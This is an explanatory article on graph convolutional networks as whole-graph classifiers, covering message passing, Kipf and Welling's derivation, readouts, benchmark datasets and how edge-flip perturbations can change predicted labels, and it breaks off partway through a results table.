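# Graph convolutional networks as graph classifiers and their vulnerability to structural perturbation

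## What does it mean to classify a graph?

Graph classification means giving one label, from a fixed list, to a whole network of connected objects, such as a molecule or a protein. One of the standard tools for this is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Thomas Kipf and Max Welling introduced in 2016. A GCN computes a vector for each object by mixing that object's description with those of its neighbours, and a pooling step then turns all the vectors into a single label. Since 2018 researchers have shown that adding or removing a few connections can change the labels GCNs give.

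### Nodes, edges and two matrices

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each of which joins two nodes. For example, without its hydrogen atoms, which some chemical datasets omit, ethanol is a graph with three nodes: two carbons (C1 and C2) and an oxygen (O3). One edge joins C1 to C2, and another joins C2 to O3. A node's degree is the number of edges that touch it, so C2 has degree 2 and the other two nodes have degree 1.

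A computer stores the graph as two matrices. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row of features per node. Here the features record only the node's element.

| | A: C1 | A: C2 | A: O3 | X: carbon | X: oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
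| O3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An edge flip adds a missing edge or removes an existing one. A structural perturbation is a set of flips that changes A and leaves X unchanged. For example, removing the edge C1–C2 and adding the edge C1–O3 turns ethanol into dimethyl ether (C–O–C) with two flips. The atoms are the same, but ethanol is a liquid at room temperature and dimethyl ether is a gas.

### One node or the whole graph

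Classification on graphs can mean two tasks, and Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) attacked models for both in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*. In node classification, the model labels individual nodes, usually in one large graph. The standard examples are citation networks, where each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and the features record which words a paper contains. Cora has 2,708 papers, 5,429 edges and 7 classes. Citeseer has 3,327 papers, 4,732 edges and 6 classes. In Dai and colleagues' split, the model learns from the labels of only 140 papers in Cora and 120 in Citeseer. The test papers are already in the graph during training, with their labels hidden.

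In graph classification, the dataset is a collection of separate graphs, each with its own label, and the test graphs are new to the model. A two-layer graph convolutional network labels a molecule using all of its nodes, but labels a paper in the Cora citation network using only the part of the graph within two steps of that paper. An attack result on Cora is therefore not, by itself, evidence about attacks on molecules.

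Four datasets recur in work on whole graphs, all part of a library of more than 120 that Morris, Kriege and colleagues presented in *TUDataset* (2020). The median sizes below come from *Certified Robustness of Graph Convolution Networks for Graph Classification under Topological Attacks*, by Jin, Shi and colleagues.

| Dataset | One graph is | The label records | Graphs | Classes | Median nodes |
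|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | a small molecule | whether it is mutagenic | 188 | 2 | 17 |
| NCI1 | a small molecule | whether it was active in a drug screen | 4,110 | 2 | 27 |
| PROTEINS | a protein | whether it is an enzyme | 1,113 | 2 | 26 |
| ENZYMES | an enzyme | which of six types of reaction it catalyses | 600 | 6 | 32 |

Edges represent different things in different datasets in this table. In MUTAG and NCI1, an edge is a chemical bond. In PROTEINS and ENZYMES, the nodes are stretches of the folded chain (helices, sheets and turns), and two nodes share an edge if they are neighbours along the chain or if one is among the other's three nearest in space. Flipping an edge in MUTAG therefore adds or removes a bond, while a flip in ENZYMES may reflect only a small error in a measured distance.

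These datasets are old and small, though still in use: *Path-Based Gradient Boosting for Graph-Level Prediction* (2026) relies on the same library. *State of the Art and Potentialities of Graph-level Learning* (2023) cites Ivanov and colleagues, who examined 54 common graph datasets and reported that they contain structurally identical graphs with different labels. No classifier that uses structure alone can label both graphs in such a pair correctly. Accuracy before any attack is also modest. Morris and colleagues trained GIN, another graph neural network (GNN, the general name for neural networks on graphs), on three of the four datasets. It labelled about 78% of NCI1 correctly, 72% of PROTEINS and 39% of ENZYMES, where random guessing among six equally likely classes would score 17%. On ENZYMES, accuracy also varied by about seven percentage points between runs. Cora and Citeseer are citation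 networks, which Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, describes as too small to tell good models apart.

### Message passing

Nearly all GNNs share one scheme. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, wrote it down in general form and showed that at least eight earlier models, Kipf and Welling's among them, were cases of it. Every node v starts with its row of X as its vector h_v. Each round, or layer, then has three steps:

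- **Collect.** For every neighbour w, compute a message M(h_v, h_w, e_vw) from the two nodes' current vectors and, where the data provide it, a description e_vw of the edge, such as the type of bond.
- **Combine.** Add up the messages from all neighbours to get m_v.
- **Update.** Replace h_v with U(h_v, m_v), a function of the old vector and the combined message.

Training sets the parameters of M and U. Every node uses the same two functions, so one model can handle graphs of any size. After the last round, a readout function merges the node vectors into one vector for the whole graph.

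In a simple example, each message is the neighbour's vector, and the update adds the sum of the messages to the node's own vector. In ethanol, the carbons start at (1, 0) and the oxygen at (0, 1). After one round, C1 has (2, 0), C2 has (2, 1) and O3 has (1, 1). C1's vector contains no information about the oxygen because the oxygen is two edges away. After a second round, C1 has (2, 0) + (2, 1) = (4, 1), where the 1 comes from the oxygen. With each round, a node receives information from nodes one edge farther away.

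Before any message passing, summing the vectors over the whole molecule gives (2, 1) for both ethanol and dimethyl ether, since they have the same atoms. After one round, the sum is (5, 2) for ethanol and (4, 3) for dimethyl ether. Message passing makes the classifier's input depend on how the atoms are connected, which is also why adding or removing an edge can change the predicted label. A GCN layer is a form of message passing that uses a weighted average instead of a plain sum.

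The scheme has to satisfy one condition. Somebody numbered the atoms, and the numbering means nothing. Three nodes allow 6 numberings, and 32 nodes allow about 2.6 × 10^35, each with its own version of A and X. As Bahi puts it, a molecule's solubility cannot depend on the order in which its atoms are listed. In symbols, if Π is a matrix that reorders the nodes, a graph classifier f must satisfy

f(Π A Πᵀ, Π X) = f(A, X).

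A network that read A as one long row of numbers would have to learn from examples that all those versions of A represent the same graph. A message-passing network doesn't have to learn this, because it sums the messages from each node's neighbors, and a sum is the same in any order. Renumbering the nodes only reorders their vectors, and a readout that takes the sum, mean or maximum of those vectors gives the same result in any order.

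### Scores, margin and loss

From the graph's vector the last layer computes a score z_c for each class c, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)).

Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over the training set. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives the correct class y. The loss is near zero when p_y is near 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero.

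For attacks the more useful quantity is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

margin = z_y − max over c ≠ y of z_c.

Suppose a classifier gives a mutagenic molecule a score of 2.0 for "mutagenic" and 1.2 for "not mutagenic". The margin is 0.8 and the probability of the correct class is 69%. If a flip moves the scores to 1.5 and 1.6, the margin becomes −0.1 and the predicted label is wrong, although the model still gives the correct class a probability of 48%.

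Raising the loss is equivalent to lowering the margin when there are two classes, but not always when there are more, such as the six in ENZYMES. An attacker can raise the loss by spreading probability over several wrong classes without any of them overtaking the right one, so the predicted label doesn't change.

### The terms of an attack

Attacks differ in when they alter the data. In an evasion attack, as *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) defines it, the model trains on clean data and then labels an altered graph. In a poisoning attack, the model trains on altered data. Against a molecule classifier, an evasion attack edits the molecule being tested, while a poisoning attack edits the training set. Poisoning can also alter training labels, which *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) treats alongside altered edges for node classification.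 On a citation network, training and test papers share one graph, so the same edit is evasion if the model stays fixed and poisoning if it is retrained afterwards.

They differ too in what the attacker knows. Dai and colleagues set out four levels:

- In a white-box attack the attacker has everything, including the model's gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes in the input.
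- In a practical black-box attack the attacker can submit graphs and gets back the predicted label together with the model's confidence.
- A harder version of the black-box attack returns the label alone.
- In a restricted black-box attack the attacker can query the model on some graphs but must alter others without querying it.

*Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) calls an attack grey-box when the attacker has partial knowledge of the target model, such as its architecture or some of its parameters. An attacker who cannot see inside the target can also train a surrogate model, plan the attack on it, and hope that the attack also works on the target. Papers use these terms loosely, which makes results harder to compare. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* counts an attack as black-box when the attacker lacks the model's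 parameters and the labels, but this definition does not specify how many queries the attacker may make.

Then there is the budget. A global budget Δ caps the number of flips in the whole graph, and a local budget δ_v caps the number at node v. Jin and colleagues use both, and so does *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025), which also lets the analyst fix in advance which pairs of nodes the attacker may touch. Local budgets need not be equal. In their experiments Jin and colleagues gave node v a budget of

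δ_v = max(0, d_v − d_max + s),

where d_v is the node's degree, d_max is the highest degree in the graph and s is the attack strength. With s = 3 and a highest degree of 5, nodes of degree 5, 4 and 3 may undergo three, two and one flips, and the rest none. Their reasoning was that a well-connected node takes more changes to shift.

The budget limits an attacker's edge flips so that the graph's correct label stays the same. With unlimited flips, an attacker could turn any graph into a real member of another class, and a good classifier should then change its label. On synthetic graphs, Dai and colleagues had the classifier count connected components, which a simple algorithm can do exactly, so they could reject any edit that changed the true count. On real data, they allowed only very few edits, close to the target node.

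Counting edge flips is a crude way to measure how much a graph has changed. Two flips turn ethanol into dimethyl ether, but two others, removing C2–O3 and adding C1–O3, only swap ethanol's carbons and leave the molecule the same. Most of the literature still counts flips. Jin, Yu and Zhang object to edge budgets for this reason in *Certifying Robust Graph Classification under Orthogonal Gromov-Wasserstein Threats*, and propose a distance between graphs that accounts for such equivalences.

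Bahi raises a more practical doubt about whether a real adversary could rewrite arbitrary edges, which is a fair question for a molecule under test. Jin and colleagues had already argued that the worst case is worth knowing even without an adversary, because harmful changes can also arise naturally. That argument is strongest for the protein datasets, where an error in the measured structure can add or remove an edge.

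### The size of the search

For an evasion attack on edges, all this comes down to one problem. Given a trained classifier, a graph (A, X) with correct label y, and the set 𝒜 of adjacency matrices within the budget, find

min over A′ in 𝒜 of margin(A′, X).

If the minimum margin is negative, some allowed set of flips changes the label, and if it is positive, none does. One altered graph with a negative margin proves that the classifier is vulnerable on the original graph. Failing to find such a graph does not prove robustness unless the search was exhaustive, so a guarantee, or certificate, needs a positive lower bound on the minimum margin.

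Exhaustive search quickly becomes infeasible. A graph with 32 nodes, the median for ENZYMES, has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs of nodes, and the attacker can flip any of them. Trying each flip on its own takes 496 runs of the classifier. There are 122,760 ways to choose two flips, about 20 million ways to choose three and about 2.5 billion ways to choose four. At a million graphs per second, trying every set of four flips would take about 40 minutes for one protein, and every set of ten would take about seven million years. Cora is much larger, with 3.7 million pairs of nodes.

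The attacker also can't approach a good answer through small adjustments, as with the pixels of an image, because an edge is either there or not. For a GCN with one layer, Jin and colleagues can still compute the exact minimum without enumerating every graph, provided that the attacker may change the two directions of an edge independently. When A has to stay symmetric, as it does for molecules, they report that no exact polynomial-time method is available.

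## What did Kipf and Welling propose, and why in that form?

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, wanted to label the papers in a citation network when only a few were already labeled. Many earlier methods trained a classifier with a penalty for giving connected papers different outputs. This assumes that connected papers are similar, and Kipf and Welling objected that edges can carry other information. They instead fed the adjacency matrix into the network itself, through a layer that needed little enough computation to work on large graphs. They derived this layer by simplifying an existing theory of filtering on graphs step by step.

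### Filtering on a graph

In an image, a convolution slides a small filter across the grid of pixels. A graph has no left or right, so there is no obvious way to slide a filter across it. In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Graphs with Fast Localized Spectral Filtering* (2016), Defferrard, Bresson and Vandergheynst avoided this problem by using the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies and turns convolution into multiplication. On a graph, the waves are the eigenvectors of a matrix called the Laplacian.

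Let N be the matrix with the entry 1/√(d_u d_v) for every edge between nodes u and v, where d is the degree, and 0 elsewhere. The normalised Laplacian is L = I − N. If x holds one number per node, then

(Lx)_v = x_v − Σ x_u / √(d_u d_v), summed over the neighbours u of v.

This is roughly how far v's value lies from its neighbours' values. An eigenvector of L is a pattern of values that L only rescales, and its eigenvalue λ is the scale factor. Ethanol (C1–C2–O3) has three:

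| Pattern over C1, C2, O3 | Eigenvalue λ |
|---|---|
| 1, 1.41, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 1 |
| 1, −1.41, 1 | 2 |

Neighbours have similar values in the first pattern and opposite signs in the last, so λ acts as a frequency. A filter multiplies each pattern by its own factor. If the columns of U are the eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, and θ lists the factors, the filtered signal is

U diag(θ) Uᵀ x.

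From right to left, Uᵀx measures how much of each pattern x contains, diag(θ) multiplies those amounts, and U adds the patterns back together.

A filter like this has as many parameters as the graph has nodes, and it isn't local. If we mark ethanol's oxygen with x = (0, 0, 1) and keep only the pattern with λ = 0, the result is (0.25, 0.35, 0.25), so applying the filter once changes the value at a carbon two bonds away. The filter is also slow to compute. Hammond, Vandergheynst and Gribonval (2009), in *Wavelets on Graphs via Spectral Graph Theory*, reported that the time needed to find all the eigenvectors grows as the cube of the number of nodes, which limits the method to graphs of a few thousand nodes. Pubmed, the largest citation network in Kipf and Welling's experiments, has 19,717 nodes.

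### From many parameters to one

Hammond and colleagues had avoided this problem when computing wavelets by making the factor for each pattern a polynomial in λ. Since U Λᵏ Uᵀ equals Lᵏ, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, the filter becomes a weighted sum of powers of L applied to x, which can be computed without the eigenvectors. The filter is also local, because the entry of Lᵏ for two nodes more than k steps apart is zero.

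They built the polynomial from Chebyshev polynomials, which follow the rule

T₀(y) = 1, T₁(y) = y, T_k(y) = 2y T_{k−1}(y) − T_{k−2}(y).

These stay between −1 and 1 when y does, and cutting off a Chebyshev series usually gives nearly the smallest worst-case error for its degree. The eigenvalues first have to fit into that range, so L becomes L̃ = 2L/λ_max − I, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. The filter of order K is then

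θ₀ T₀(L̃)x + θ₁ T₁(L̃)x + … + θ_K T_K(L̃)x.

Each term needs one more multiplication by a matrix that is mostly zeros, so the total computation is proportional to K times the number of edges. *Long-Range Graph Wavelet Networks* (2025), for example, still uses this technique.

Defferrard and colleagues had a network learn the coefficients θ. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they treated pixels as nodes and classified 99.14% of images correctly, compared with 99.33% for an ordinary convolutional network. Their model labelled whole inputs, but every image shared the same graph and only the pixel values differed.

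Kipf and Welling cut the polynomial to K = 1. One layer then reaches only immediate neighbours, but stacking layers restores the reach. They expected less overfitting on graphs where degrees vary widely, and for the same computing budget they could afford more layers. They also set λ_max to 2, on the grounds that training would adjust to any error in scale. With those two choices L̃ becomes L − I = −N, and the filter is

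θ₀ x − θ₁ N x.

Next they merged the two parameters by setting θ = θ₀ = −θ₁, again to limit overfitting and save computation:

θ (I + N) x.

Merging the two parameters makes the layer less flexible. When they are separate, setting θ₀ = θ₁ gives a multiple of Lx, the difference between a node's features and its neighbours'. The merged filter can only add a node's features to its neighbours'. The layer therefore still smooths features along edges, even though Kipf and Welling dropped the penalty that pushed neighbours towards the same output.

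### The renormalization trick

The last change concerns the effect of stacking layers. Since I + N = 2I − L, each layer multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue λ by 2 − λ. The eigenvalues of L lie between 0 and 2, so this factor does too. In ethanol the three factors are 2, 1 and 0. After ten layers, the first pattern has grown by a factor of 1,024 and the last has vanished. Kipf and Welling warned that this can cause numerical instability and exploding or vanishing gradients during training.

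What they called the renormalization trick adds a loop from every node to itself first and normalises afterwards. It replaces I + N with

S = D^(-1/2) (A + I) D^(-1/2),

where D holds the row sums of A + I. This is a substitution, since the two matrices aren't equal. The largest eigenvalue of S is 1, so repeated multiplication can't blow up. For ethanol the eigenvalues are 1, 0.5 and −0.17.

Even without the renormalization trick, two layers can multiply a pattern by at most 4, and the weights can absorb that, so the instability argument applies mainly to deep networks. In *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found another benefit of self-loops. They proved that self-loops shrink the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, which fell from about 2 to about 1.5 on the citation networks. Without self-loops, multiplying by N scales a pattern by 1 − λ, where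 λ is the pattern's Laplacian eigenvalue. This factor is close to −1 for the highest frequencies, so an odd number of steps flips their sign. In their tests, accuracy dropped at odd numbers of steps without self-loops but not with them.

### What one layer computes

Nodes have many features, so x becomes a matrix H with one row per node, and θ becomes a weight matrix W that mixes the features. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, comes last:

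H′ = ReLU(S H W).

For a single node v, multiplying by S gives

h_v / (d_v + 1) + Σ h_u / √((d_v + 1)(d_u + 1)), summed over the neighbours u of v.

Each node keeps a share of its own vector and adds a share of each neighbour's, with less weight on neighbours that have many connections. A node of degree 3 gives weight 0.25 to a neighbour of degree 3 and only 0.05 to a neighbour of degree 99. In ethanol, where carbons start at (1, 0) and oxygen at (0, 1), C1 moves to (0.91, 0), C2 to (0.74, 0.41) and O3 to (0.41, 0.50). The weights at a node don't add up to exactly 1, whereas they do in the plain average P = D^(-1) (A + I). Flipping an edge also changes the degrees of its endpoints, and therefore the weights on their other edges, which matters for robustness.

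Kipf and Welling used two layers for most of their experiments:

Z = softmax(S ReLU(S X W₀) W₁).

The output Z has one row of class probabilities per node, and training minimises the cross-entropy over the labelled nodes. The network has no readout to combine these rows into a prediction for the whole graph. It also can't distinguish types of edge, as Kipf and Welling acknowledged, so it would treat single and double bonds in a molecule alike.

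### A second reading: colouring nodes

In an appendix, Kipf and Welling offered another way to understand the layer, through a procedure for telling graphs apart that Boris Weisfeiler and A. A. Lehman published in 1968. The procedure starts by giving each node a colour according to its features. In every round, it gives each node a new colour that depends on the node's current colour and its neighbours' colours, counting repeats. Two nodes get the same new colour only if they match on both. The procedure stops when a round produces no new distinctions. If two graphs end up with different numbers of nodes of any colour, they have different structures.

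One round distinguishes ethanol from dimethyl ether, just as one round of message passing did. In ethanol, one carbon is next to a carbon, the other is next to a carbon and an oxygen, and the oxygen is next to one carbon. In dimethyl ether, both carbons are next to the oxygen and not to each other. The procedure fails to distinguish some graphs, such as a ring of six identical nodes and two separate rings of three, because every node in both graphs has two neighbours of its own colour after every round.

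A GCN layer works similarly, but replaces the recolouring rule with a weighted sum, a trainable matrix and a nonlinear function. Kipf and Welling called the network, "loosely speaking", a trainable generalisation of the recolouring procedure. They ran a three-layer GCN with random, untrained weights on a well-known social network of 34 karate club members. It placed members of the same community near one another about as well as DeepWalk, a method that requires training. When trained for 300 steps with one labelled member in each of the four communities, the GCN separated the groups.

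Later work showed that the analogy is loose. Xu, Hu and colleagues proved in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) that no message-passing network of this kind can distinguish two graphs that the colouring procedure can't. They also showed that averaging loses counts, so a node with one red and one green neighbour gets the same average as a node with two of each. Their graph isomorphism network (GIN) sums the neighbours' features instead, and they proved that it can match the colouring procedure.

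A plain GCN can do worse than lose counts, because it can fail to distinguish nodes that the colouring procedure tells apart. Geerts, Mazowiecki and Pérez (2020) proved in *Let's Agree to Degree* that a plain GCN can't simulate the procedure. For example, formaldehyde without its hydrogens is one carbon joined to one oxygen, which the colouring always distinguishes. In the GCN, all four entries of S are 1/2, so after one layer both atoms have the vector (0.5, 0.5) and no later layer can tell them apart. Replacing A + I with A + λI, where λ is a trainable weight on the node itself, fixes this. With λ = 2, the atoms get (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67). Kipf and Welling had suggested this parameter as an option for some datasets.

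However, Geerts and colleagues found that a GCN can be one round ahead of the colouring, because S contains the degrees from the start. This qualifies some of Xu and colleagues' results, because they modelled the GCN as a plain average. If every node in ethanol has the feature 1, a plain average leaves 1 everywhere, while S gives 0.91, 1.15 and 0.91. Xu and colleagues' averaging network scored 50% on a two-class set of Reddit discussion graphs with identical node features, no better than guessing, against 92% for GIN. This result applies to P, and a network using S would at least have had the degrees to work with.

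On whole graphs with informative features, the averaging network did much better. It scored 85.6% on MUTAG (GIN scored 89.4%), 76.0% on PROTEINS (GIN 76.2%) and 80.2% on NCI1 (GIN 82.7%). Xu and colleagues used the same cross-validation scores to choose when to stop training and to report accuracy, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

### The 2016 experiments

Kipf and Welling tested their network only on classifying nodes. Their published code expects one adjacency matrix and a table with one row of labels per node. They trained on 20 labelled papers per class, tuned the settings on 500 more and tested on 1,000. They chose the settings, including a hidden layer of 16 units, on the Cora citation network alone, then reused them on Citeseer and Pubmed.

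Over 100 runs with random starting weights, the network correctly labelled an average of 81.5% of the test papers on Cora, 70.3% on Citeseer and 79.0% on Pubmed. The best earlier methods in Kipf and Welling's comparison reached 75.7%, 69.1% and 77.2%. Training on Cora took four seconds. On ten random splits of the data, the averages were lower, at 80.1%, 67.9% and 78.9%, so the narrow lead on Citeseer may partly reflect the choice of split.

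They also swapped S for the earlier steps of the derivation and kept the rest of the network the same. This table gives accuracy in percent, with Θ for the trainable weights:

| Rule in each layer | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, K = 3 | 69.8 | 79.5 | 74.4 |
| Chebyshev, K = 2 | 69.6 | 81.2 | 73.8 |
| Two parameters: XΘ₀ + NXΘ₁ | 68.3 | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| One parameter: (I + N)XΘ | 69.3 | 79.2 | 77.4 |
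| Renormalised: SXΘ | 70.3 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| Neighbours only: NXΘ | 68.7 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| No edges: XΘ | 46.5 | 55.1 | 71.4 |

S came first on all three datasets, but on Cora all the rules that used the edges scored within 2.3 points of each other, while removing the edges lowered accuracy by 26 points. Mixing the neighbours at all matters far more than which rule mixes them, and the derivation explains only a small part of the accuracy. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports a similar gap. Its two-layer networks scored 80% with edges and 56% without, and its one-layer networks scored 71% and 53%. On Pubmed, where the words in a paper are a better guide to its class, edges added less than 8 points.

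A classifier that relies so heavily on its graph's edges could plausibly make errors when someone changes them. Kipf and Welling didn't test their model on altered graphs, so their accuracies are not evidence for or against its robustness.

Kipf and Welling tested the effect of depth in a separate experiment with up to ten layers, using all the labels and five-fold cross-validation. Two or three layers worked best on all three datasets. Beyond seven, training became difficult unless they added each layer's input to its output (a residual connection). They attributed the difficulty to the larger neighbourhood that each node draws on as layers are added, and to overfitting as the number of parameters grows.

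### Why it became the standard object of study

The network is small. On Cora, with 1,433 word features, 16 hidden units and 7 classes, the two weight matrices together have 23,040 entries, and adding papers or citations to the graph doesn't change that number. The computation needed for a run grows in proportion to the number of edges.

It is also easy to analyse. Wu and colleagues suspected that most of the benefit came from mixing neighbours, and they removed the ReLU between layers. The two weight matrices then collapse into one, Θ, and for K layers the formula becomes

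Z = softmax(Sᴷ X Θ).

They called this simple graph convolution. SᴷX has no trainable parameters, so it is computed once, and the only part left to train is logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. Simple graph convolution scored 81.0% on Cora, 71.9% on Citeseer and 78.9% on Pubmed, against 81.4%, 70.9% and 79.0% for a GCN in the same tests. Training on Pubmed took 0.29 seconds, compared with 8.31 for the GCN. On a Reddit network of 233,000 posts and 11.6 million edges, it trained in 2.7 seconds, while the GCN ran out of memory.

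There is less evidence on whole graphs. Wu and colleagues put their simplified layers into an existing graph classifier and got 71.0% accuracy on NCI1, which they described as on par with the GCN version and far behind GIN. Dropping the ReLU seems to lower a GCN's accuracy only slightly there too.

Without the ReLU, the effect of an edge is easy to calculate by hand. The entry of S² for two nodes is the sum of the weights of all two-step routes between them. In ethanol, the only such route from O3 to C1 runs through C2, and its weight is 0.41 × 0.41, or one sixth, so C1 receives a sixth of the oxygen's vector. Removing the bond between C2 and O3 reduces that share to zero. The scores before the softmax are a polynomial in S but not in A, because the node degrees appear in the denominators of S. Attackers later used linearised GCNs of this kind as surrogate models.

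The same formula gives another reason to limit depth. As K grows, Sᴷ removes every pattern except the one with eigenvalue 1, an effect known as over-smoothing. After ten steps on ethanol, carbon C1 and oxygen O3 both have the vector (0.64, 0.29), which makes them indistinguishable.

GCNs remain a common baseline. In *Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks*, Luo, Shi and Wu (2025) gave the GCN and two other older networks up to six standard components, including residual connections, edge features and information about each node's position in the graph. They tested the enhanced networks on 14 datasets, most of which require predictions about whole graphs. At least one of the three ranked in the top three on every dataset, and on eight datasets one of them ranked first, ahead of newer models in which every node exchanges information with every other. Some of the enhanced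 networks had as many as 20 layers.

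## How does a two-layer GCN give one label to a whole graph?

Kipf and Welling's network stops at one row of class probabilities per node. To label a whole graph, the usual design keeps their layers, merges the node vectors into one vector with a readout, and multiplies that vector by one more weight matrix:

H₁ = ReLU(S X W₀)

H₂ = ReLU(S H₁ W₁)

r = readout(H₂)

z = r U + b.

The first two lines are the convolutions. U has one column per class, b holds one constant per class, and z holds the class scores. The length of r depends on the number of hidden units, not the number of nodes, so the same U works for every graph. Training adjusts all the weights together, using one label per graph. Atoms in the NCI1 dataset come in 37 types, so a network with 64 hidden units and two classes has 37 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 2 = 6,592 weights.

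### A worked example

An example graph has four nodes and two edges, 1–2 and 3–4. Each node has a single feature, which is 1 for nodes 1 and 2 and −1 for nodes 3 and 4. Both convolutions have weight 1, the readout is the mean, and the classifier labels the graph A if the readout exceeds 0.4 and B otherwise.

Every node has one neighbour, so each row of S has two entries of ½, one for the node and one for its neighbour. Node 1 gets ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, and node 3 gets −1.

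| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| First layer, after mixing | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| First layer, after ReLU | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second layer, after mixing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second layer, after ReLU | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The mean of the last row is 0.5, so the label is A. If we treat the readout as the score of class A and the constant 0.4 as the score of class B, the margin is 0.1.

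Without the ReLU, the 1s and −1s would cancel, the readout would be 0 and the label would be B. Each edge joins two nodes with equal values, so deleting both edges would leave every number in the table unchanged. Adding an edge between the two pairs would change some of the numbers.

### What "two-layer" counts

For Kipf and Welling, a two-layer GCN has two convolutions. Some papers on certificates work with a smaller network. Jin and colleagues mainly analyse one convolution followed by a readout and an output matrix,

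z = readout(σ(P X W)) U,

where σ is the activation function, such as ReLU. They call this a one-layer GCN, but it has two weight matrices, and anyone who counts the output layer would call it two-layer. Xu and colleagues count the input as a layer, so their five-layer networks have four rounds of message passing.

A second convolution lets each node use information from its neighbours' neighbours as well as its neighbours. Jin and colleagues argue that it isn't essential for classifying whole graphs, because U and the pooling weights are trainable parts that a node classifier lacks. These parts make the classifier more flexible, but they don't give each node information from farther away in the graph.

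### Four readouts

The mean and the sum are the simplest readouts. The maximum takes the largest value in each column separately, so its result can combine values from different nodes. Attention gives each node v a weight α_v, where the weights are never negative and add up to 1, and takes the weighted average. For ethanol after one GCN layer, where C1 has (0.91, 0), C2 has (0.74, 0.41) and O3 has (0.41, 0.50), they give:

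| Readout | Carbon | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Sum | 2.06 | 0.91 |
| Maximum | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Attention with weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The sum grows with the size of the graph. It would double for a graph made of two separate ethanol molecules, while the mean and the maximum would stay the same. If the output layer uses the same U and has no constants b, the sum and the mean give the same label, because the sum over n nodes is n times the mean, and multiplying every score by n doesn't change which is highest. With constants, the labels can differ. In the four-node example the sum is 2, and the threshold would have to rise from 0.4 to 1.6 to match the mean readout.

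Mean and max pooling also respond differently when one node's vector changes. The mean moves by 1/n of the change, while the maximum may not move, or may move by the full amount if that node held the largest value. In attention pooling, the weights could also change with the edges. Jin and colleagues prevent this by making the weights α depend on X but not on A. The mean is then the special case in which every weight is 1/n.

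No readout is best for every kind of graph. Xu and colleagues used the sum for molecules and proteins and the mean for social networks, because those choices gave better test accuracy. Luo and colleagues describe the mean as a common choice for predictions about whole graphs.

### What averaging cannot distinguish

If every node has the same features and the network mixes neighbours with P, the plain average, all nodes stay identical after every layer, whatever the edges are. A mean readout then returns the same result for every graph, so no edge flip can change the label, but the classifier can't distinguish between graphs either. A sum readout also reflects the number of nodes, which edge flips don't change. Using S instead of P helps only if node degrees differ, because the two matrices are equal when every node has the same degree.

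Xu and colleagues worked out in general what each way of combining vectors can distinguish. Their results apply both to mixing neighbours and to the readout, since both combine a collection in which values may repeat:

- The sum can give every different collection a different result, provided that a suitable function transforms each vector first.
- The mean keeps only proportions, not counts.
- The maximum keeps only which values occur. One carbon and one oxygen give the same maximum as nine carbons and one oxygen.

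The condition on the sum matters for GCNs because a GCN layer transforms vectors with a single matrix and a ReLU, and Xu and colleagues proved that this can give different collections of vectors the same sum. For example, suppose one group has two nodes with the values 2 and 3, and another has five nodes with the value 1 each. Multiplying each value by a weight w, applying ReLU and adding the results gives both groups 5w if w is positive and 0 otherwise. Adding a constant before the ReLU can separate this pair, but they showed that one such layer still can't represent every function of a collection. GIN uses a small two-layer network for this step.

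In their experiments, the averaging network that guessed at random on two classes of Reddit discussions also did so on a set with five classes, scoring 20% against 57.5% for GIN. Because all nodes had identical features, it would have scored the same with any edges, so no attack on the edges could have lowered its accuracy. With node degrees as features, a version of the averaging network with a stronger transformation reached 71.2% on the two-class set and 41.3% on the five-class set, still far below GIN.

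Averaging does much less harm when features are varied. Xu and colleagues noted that the mean can distinguish as much as the sum if feature vectors rarely repeat, and they suggested this as a reason why averaging works well for classifying papers in citation networks. Averaging is less suited to molecules because many atoms share an element, but the gap between the mean and the sum in their tests was still only a few points.

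### How much do trained models use the edges?

Errica, Podda and colleagues (2019), in *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, compared five GNNs with simple baselines that don't use edges. They trained models more than 47,000 times on nine datasets and never used the test data to choose settings. For most of the molecule and protein datasets, the baseline summed the features of all nodes, which amounts to counting the nodes of each type, and passed the counts to a small neural network. For ENZYMES, which has richer features, the baseline transformed each node's features before summing them.

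This table gives the accuracy in percent for the baseline and three of the GNNs. D&D is a set of 1,178 protein graphs with 284 nodes on average.

| | D&D | PROTEINS | ENZYMES | NCI1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without edges | 78.4 | 75.8 | 65.2 | 69.8 |
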